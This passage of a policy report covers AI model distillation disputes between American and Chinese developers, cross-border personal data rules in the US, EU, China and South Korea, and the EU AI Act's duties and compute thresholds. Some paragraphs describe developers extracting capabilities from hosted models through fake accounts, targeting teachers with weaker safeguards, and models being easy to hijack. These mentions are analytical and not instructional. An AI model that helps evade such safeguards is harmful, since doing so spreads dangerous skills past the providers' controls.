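3. Discard the answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to give the saved answer to each question.

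Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described the original technique in 2015. It trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it picks one. After "The patient has a", for example, the teacher might give "fever" 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. If p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's, training minimises −Σ p log q, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns from this one example that "cough" was also reasonable and "rash" was less likely.

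A student trained on text alone receives only the word the teacher produced, perhaps "fever", and training minimises −log q, where q is the probability the student assigned to that word. The student would need many answers to similar questions to learn what it could from the teacher's full probabilities. But every hosted model provides text, while the operator usually keeps the full probabilities private. The American allegations mostly concern text.

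A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a final answer, so the teacher model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

Developers are authorised to distil their own models, and open-weight models if the licence allows it. OpenAI's terms restrict using its answers to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation itself is not illegal, but a company that ignores these terms is breaking a contract.

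### The allegations and the replies

OpenAI began raising the issue publicly in early 2025, but the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

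Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of the MiniMax activity with the company's public product plans. Outsiders cannot check the matches without Anthropic's account records.

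In June the company told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Its figures in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much higher:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
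| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Either Alibaba's activity grew very quickly after the June letter, or Anthropic had at first found only part of it. The totals overstate the amount of training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, according to Anthropic, and many of Moonshot's were requests from its own customers.

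Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Moonshot then presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi model, and both companies saved exchanges for training. One Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If the account is accurate, Chinese companies gave an American company information about Chinese and Russian state activity that the US government would normally need spies to get. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate.

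The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's foreign ministry answered instead, calling the American claims "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

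Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian is not neutral either, since SenseTime features in Anthropic's September report. But Anthropic does have a commercial interest. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for American controls on chip exports to China.

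### The American government's version

On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made broadly the same accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' AI development, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

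Some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

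The claim about Kimi K3 needs similar qualification. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*), and the agencies repeated the charge. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, which can strongly affect skills such as coding, but not for most of the training.

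### How much distillation explains

Distilled answers are a small part of what a model learns from. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion of them. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion, about 1% of that amount. Coding sessions can be much longer, but a developer would still need to gather most of its data elsewhere and have enough chips to process it.

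A small amount of good data can make a big difference late in training. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one on answers from R1 and the other through large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher model. The first solved 72.6% of problems from an American mathematics competition, and the second solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the current best models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

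Chinese researchers have used American models in the same way. AsiaOne describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that began with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. Translation turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a large Qwen model. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. In both experiments, Alibaba had already paid to train the Qwen model, which was the expensive part.

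Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the public figures do not measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector as a whole.

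The best evidence would come from cutting off distillers' access to the teacher model, and American developers have begun to do this. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early data that new defences had cut the amount distillers collected by 90 to 99%. A month later, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

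This suggests that distillation matters, but one model's delay, which could have several causes, is weak evidence. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model perform as well as models about three to four times its size. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British tests in December, but it was already out by October, too early to show the effect of the new defences. Models that Chinese developers train in 2027 will be a better test.

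On current evidence, distillation probably saves money and shortens the delay before Chinese models match American ones, but it works only for developers who already have strong models and a lot of computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. He is probably right about companies that only imitate, but a company could use distillation to catch up cheaply and then try to move ahead with its own research.

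### What Washington has done

The United States has mostly used diplomacy and advice. In July Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some distillation could be intellectual property theft. The regulators said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

In their non-binding September advisory, the agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

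By mid-October, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called for such listings and for Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill on distillation. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST help develop federal guidance for companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

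A listing would have limited effect. Chinese companies already need licences for advanced American chips, and a rule against exporting to a company would not stop it from collecting a hosted model's answers if those answers are not exports. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. The Treasury's sanctions could be an alternative, since those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind them protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order.

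Other areas of law fit no better. American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answers may not qualify. A company would struggle to claim that answers it sells to millions of customers are a trade secret, although it has a stronger case for reasoning it keeps hidden. It could sue for breach of contract, but would have to enforce the judgment against a company in China. Fraud is easier to define when someone opens accounts with false identities or stolen cards, and prosecutors could act on that without deciding who owns an answer.

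### Security, fairness and foreign customers

Anthropic argues that distillation spreads dangerous skills without the safeguards around them, and that publishing the student model's weights makes this worse. It also says that rapid Chinese progress gives the false impression that chip controls don't work. Its most worrying example is Z.ai, which it says targeted the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

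The argument is persuasive about skills but less so about safeguards. A student model does not automatically come with the teacher's filters and monitoring, but its developer can add new ones. For example, Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro to refuse some of the tasks in the British cyber tests, whatever data it had used. If Chinese developers stopped distilling, their models might improve more slowly without becoming any safer at a given level of skill.

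Chinese critics see a double standard, because American developers built their models on text from millions of people who never gave permission. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, an American judge found in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Separating the act of training from the way the material was obtained would also help in disputes over distillation. A company that trained its models on other people's writing cannot easily object to a rival merely for training on those models' answers, but it has a good case against fake accounts, stolen cards and the secret transfer of customers' data.

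Defences can also harm honest users. Anthropic's filters may block harmless requests in up to 0.1% of cases, and some developers have had to update their software, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, a business sending a million requests a month could lose up to 1,000. The agencies' advice to alter answers subtly is riskier, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. A start-up in Jakarta that suddenly sends many similar requests could look much like a distiller. If it cannot trust the answers, it has a reason to switch to a Chinese open-weight model.

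In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubted in July that American efforts would succeed. Anthropic's October figures suggest that a single company can do more than he expected, but a distiller can switch to another teacher model. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on Fable 5's cyber skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because Z.ai judged their safeguards weaker. American developers therefore have to protect all their strong models to a similar standard, and the US government has so far recommended this but not required it.

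## Personal data: American, European and Chinese limits on transfers abroad

A start-up in Jakarta that switches from an American model to DeepSeek's app still sends its questions abroad, but to China instead of the United States. Those questions may contain customers' names, medical notes or unpublished plans. In early 2025, DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept user data on servers in China. Several governments restricted the app that year, mostly for this reason.

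Governments also worry about personal records that companies sell or store in bulk. Developers can train models on these records, and intelligence services can use AI to combine records that look harmless separately, for example to find army officers who have debts and live near a particular base.

### Demonstrated and feared harms

The best evidence of harm concerns location data and does not depend on AI. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, reports that US Central Command confirmed in April that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. Licata helped run the Justice Department's data security programme and wants more funding for it, but much of his evidence comes from others. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American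 service members for 12 to 32 cents each, or less than $10,000 in total. The records included home addresses, health conditions and financial details.

Removing names from personal data gives little protection. In 2019 the New York Times analysed supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans and worked out where the president had been by tracking one Secret Service agent.

There is less evidence about AI services. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which Chinese intelligence used a foreigner's DeepSeek prompts, though the fear that it could is reasonable because Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including users' chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that the app had sent prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese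 parent company, without users' consent. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek shared user information with the Chinese state, but offered no public evidence.

The benefit a hostile state would get from training on Americans' records is also mostly predicted rather than demonstrated. Researchers have shown that a model can repeat its training data, which is a related danger. In 2020 a team got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

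### The American bulk data rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but since April 2025 it has restricted deals that would give certain foreigners access to Americans' data. The rule, 28 C.F.R. Part 202, lists six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", including companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned from there, and people who live there.

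The rule applies once the data reaches a certain volume within twelve months. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) gives these thresholds:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
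| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

The thresholds apply even to anonymous or encrypted data. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites or for sensitive data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff.

Americans may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, a practice the rule calls data brokerage. They also may not give such a person access to bulk genomic data under any commercial arrangement. They may give a covered person access to other types of data as a supplier, employee or investor if they meet federal security requirements.

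The rule's text, which the Department of Justice published in January 2025, includes an example about a chatbot. Suppose that a Beijing company's American subsidiary trains a medical chatbot on the records of 12,000 American patients, then sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The rule applies in four steps:

1. *The seller.* The subsidiary counts as a US person because it is organised solely under American law, even though its owner is Chinese.
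2. *The buyer.* The parent is a covered person because it has its headquarters in China.
3. *The data.* Records on 12,000 patients exceed the threshold of 10,000 for health data.
4. *The deal.* The subscription counts as data brokerage if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce patients' records when prompted.

The sale to the parent is therefore illegal, even though nobody sends the parent a file of records. Data on 8,000 patients would fall below the threshold, unless it also included something like voice prints, which would lower the threshold to 1,000. A German company outside Chinese control could subscribe, but its contract would have to forbid passing the data on to a covered person.

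The rule does little to limit the data that people give DeepSeek by using its app. Its definition of data brokerage excludes data that the recipient collects directly from the people it describes, so an American who types her medical history into the app seems to fall outside the ban. But a hospital that paid DeepSeek to process 10,000 patients' files would need to follow the rules for suppliers.

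Government bodies have therefore dealt with the app separately. The US Navy told its staff to avoid it in January 2025, and Texas banned it from state devices a few days later. On 19 October 2026 the federal government barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems because its use could send sensitive data to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters story. Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's directive also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, writes that the directive does not cover private computers and that agencies may struggle to find those other applications.

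An application that runs DeepSeek's open weights on an American server does not have to send anything to China, so the risk of data transfer is a weak reason to ban it. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack would be a better reason. *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

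The bulk data rule has applied in full since October 2025 (White & Case 2026). Violators face civil fines of up to $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force*. But Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had "largely remained inert" since the department issued its guidance in April 2025, and he was still calling for the first civil enforcement actions. The administration requested no money for the programme in 2027, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year.

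In the same article, Licata reports that 33 data brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, foreign actors in 2025. California's definition of foreign actors covers governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The disclosures would be an obvious place to start an investigation, but they do not prove that the brokers broke the federal rule, which has its own thresholds and applied for only part of 2025.

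### European transfers and the Latombe case

The EU bases its limits on a right to privacy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that sends personal data out of Europe must ensure that the data keeps its protection. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Without one, companies mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to European rules. The sender must also check that the recipient's government cannot override those clauses.

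American surveillance has made it difficult to transfer personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement with the United States in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). After the second ruling, President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and his administration created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. On that basis, the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision in July 2023 for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The decision allows a French insurer to send a customer's file to a hosted American model if the provider has joined.

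Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but lost in September 2025. The court held that American protection need not be identical to Europe's, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). It also held that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

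Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on four grounds, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) sets out:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent enough.
- The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law", because the executive branch created it.
- Bulk collection needs approval in advance from a judge or other authority.
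- The president should not be able to update the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret.

The framework has since developed another weakness. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the adequacy decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, asked the European Commission to review the adequacy decision.

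American and European officials said in November that the framework was safe, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The Commission's representative argued that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Max Schrems, the Austrian activist whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements, was preparing a new complaint based on the ruling. EU courts normally judge a decision by the facts at the time the Commission made it, so Schrems's case may test the FTC's independence more directly than Latombe's.

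In November, more than 3,700 organisations were taking part and the Court of Justice had not yet ruled. If it annuls the decision, companies can fall back on standard clauses, but these also carry legal risk. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers to the United States that relied on such clauses.

The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China, and European regulators soon acted against DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it kept it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although some users could still reach the website.

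Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet the transfer rules or withdraw its app. The company did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies had to review her notice but did not have to remove the app, and neither announced a removal in the following months. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no office in the EU.

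Her legal argument was open to challenge. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, a person who gives their own data directly to a foreign company has not made a "transfer" under the GDPR. The American rule has much the same gap. But a foreign company that offers its service to people in Europe must still meet the GDPR's other duties, including explaining what it does with their data and keeping it secure.

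### Chinese security assessments and exemptions

China controls data leaving the country more directly than either the United States or the EU. Since September 2022, companies have needed a government security assessment before large or sensitive exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can refuse permission. Foreign companies complained that they needed approval for routine business, and in March 2024 the regulator relaxed the requirements. For most companies, the rules now depend on how much data they export in a calendar year:

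- *Security assessment:* data on at least 1 million people, or sensitive data, such as medical or financial records, on at least 10,000.
- *Standard contract or certification:* data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000.
- *No procedure:* data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive.

Under Chinese rules, a Shanghai retailer that sends 600,000 customers' names to an AI service in Singapore would need a standard contract or a certificate. Separate exemptions cover data needed for purposes such as hotel bookings, cross-border purchases and staff management. Companies always need an assessment to export "important data", a broad category of information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Since 2024, however, they have been able to assume that their data is not in this category unless an authority has told them it is or published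 a notice saying so.

By March 2025 the regulator had completed 298 assessments. Of the 44 that involved important data, it rejected seven. Detailed rules for certification took effect in January 2026, so companies can now use that route as well as assessments and contracts.

The 2024 exemptions also help Chinese AI services with foreign customers. A company can bring personal data from abroad into China, process it there and send the result back without an assessment, as long as it adds no Chinese personal data or important data. Chinese export rules therefore do not stop DeepSeek from answering an Italian user's question. A foreign investigator would find it harder to get the stored question, because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data held in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

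### South Korea's changes to DeepSeek

South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek than European regulators did. In February 2025, its Personal Information Protection Commission persuaded the company to suspend new downloads while the commission investigated, though existing users could keep using the app. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had given users no way to keep their prompts out of training.

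DeepSeek appointed a local representative, added an opt-out, stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate and published a privacy policy in Korean. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent to the affiliate. The app returned to Korean stores in late April, about ten weeks after the suspension.

In early February 2025, Taiwan's government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's services because of the risk to information security, and did not restrict private users. The ban protects official data but places no requirements on DeepSeek, so the company has no particular reason to change the app.

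The Korean commission had leverage over DeepSeek because it controlled something the company wanted and listed faults that engineers and lawyers could fix within weeks. The Berlin commissioner's main objection was that the Chinese state could access the data, which DeepSeek could not fix without changing where and how it ran the service. Italy's consumer authority raised a narrower issue and had more success than the country's privacy authority. In January 2026, the consumer authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong.

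### The CLOUD Act and the limits of local storage

Many governments try to protect data by keeping it within their borders, but American law limits the protection this gives. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company argued that a US warrant did not apply to data held in Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

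Under the act, officials still generally need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to get the content of messages, though intelligence agencies have separate powers. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on older and less certain legal principles.

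In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened to the public bodies in question. A French ministry's choice of provider may therefore matter more than where its data is stored. But even a French provider could come under American jurisdiction if it did enough business in the United States.

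Encryption solves only part of the problem. If a ministry encrypts its archive and keeps the key, its cloud provider can hand over only unreadable files. But a hosted AI model usually has to process prompts in readable form, so the provider's systems handle the text at least briefly. To reduce this exposure, the ministry could use hardware that shields data during processing, require the provider to keep no records, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

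Remote access creates the same difficulty with China. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data, which was mainly stored elsewhere, and the company had not shown that the data was properly protected. If DeepSeek moved its European users' prompts to a data centre in Frankfurt, regulators would still ask who could access them from Hangzhou.

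### Influence or fragmentation

The American response to the EU's court rulings is the strongest evidence that data rules can change another state's behaviour. Because American companies needed European data, the United States placed new limits on its intelligence agencies and set up a body to hear foreigners' complaints. This policy change meets the test of following a threat and going in the direction the EU wanted. But Biden made it by executive order, so a later president could reverse it without Congress.

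Adequacy decisions have also influenced privacy rules in smaller economies. Japan adopted additional rules for European data before the European Commission granted it an adequacy decision in 2019. South Korea gave its privacy commission, which later dealt with DeepSeek, more independence in 2020 and got its own decision the following year. Both countries had domestic reasons for reform, but the European Commission had pressed for these particular changes.

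Trade agreements often limit the restrictions governments can place on data. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, forbids each government to require companies to keep their computers in its country as a condition of doing business there. Security exceptions in such agreements leave room for measures like the American bulk data rule. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting proposals for free data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it wanted more room to regulate technology companies at home.

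The United States has since used tariffs to open other countries' data markets. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate, as part of a deal that cut a threatened tariff from 32% to 19%. Indonesia changed its position under pressure over access to the American market for goods. Washington's data rule has probably had less influence abroad. It requires foreign buyers of American data to accept limits on resale, but because the programme is dormant, they have little reason to fear the consequences of a violation.

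Economists have found that restricting data has substantial economic costs. In a 2024 study, Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and estimated that the GDPR led the European companies to store 26% less data within two years. Some of this reduction was what the law intended, since companies may have deleted data they did not need. A 2025 study by the WTO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that world output would fall by about 4.5% in an extreme scenario where every country fully restricted data flows. The study also estimated losses if governments removed all safeguards, because people would trust digital services less.

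Overlapping restrictions can stop a company from using its data. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla export the driving videos it had recorded there, while the United States would not let the company train its self-driving software in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese roads from the public internet.

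## Europe and other states without a leading developer

The EU's data rules helped push Washington into limiting its intelligence agencies, because American companies needed European data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same idea to AI models. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the Act, wherever it is based. The EU can therefore set conditions for American and Chinese developers, but it cannot use the Act to guarantee Europeans access to those developers' models.

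### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, companies that offer such models have had to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

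Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. A developer that knows it is building one must notify the Commission. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The American benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks.

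The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

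The code has less legal force than its list of signatories suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. An amendment in July 2026 also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

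### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore faces the stricter European duties but is not a frontier model in California. The two laws also define serious harm differently, so an incident report written for one may not satisfy the other.

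Regulators use training compute because developers can estimate it in advance, but recent evidence suggests it is becoming a less precise guide to what a model can do.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has access to the real figures, and he added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic colleague clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. California also counts that compute, so the figure can fairly be compared with the state's threshold.

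If Kaplan is right, California's definition excludes most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic may still be subject to the law, because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A reply to backslashN points out that Kaplan's statement could be true even if Mythos and Fable exceeded that threshold.

The EU's lower compute threshold probably covers more of these models, but Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some may have fallen below 10^25 as well. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU and South Korea can also bring models that fall below the compute threshold into scope, based on capabilities or by official designation. California's definition depends on compute alone.

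Even the EU's presumption will weaken with time. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, that compute will fall tenfold in about 27 months. By early 2029, a developer could match a model that now needs 10^26 operations while staying below 10^25.

backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements based on monitoring large data centres. That may prove right, but 10^26 operations is still a great deal of work. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need about 29 days to perform them.

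Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested a measure called pretraining loss. It is the average over a body of text of the same −log q that developers minimise in distillation, so a model that predicts the next word better has a lower loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on loss limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

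Loss would reflect improvements from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in their ability to hack. Kaplan supports shared measures but says loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

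### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and order a model off the European market. However, it cannot retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Procedural rules from 20 July set out how it may examine a model, including through the interfaces that business customers use, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

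The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI's ChatGPT would be an example. The amendment also postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but kept the August start date for general-purpose models.

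So far the AI Office has proceeded gently. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents such developers, read the requests as a sign that the office now expected them to have their documents ready.

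The EU AI Office has a small staff for its work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

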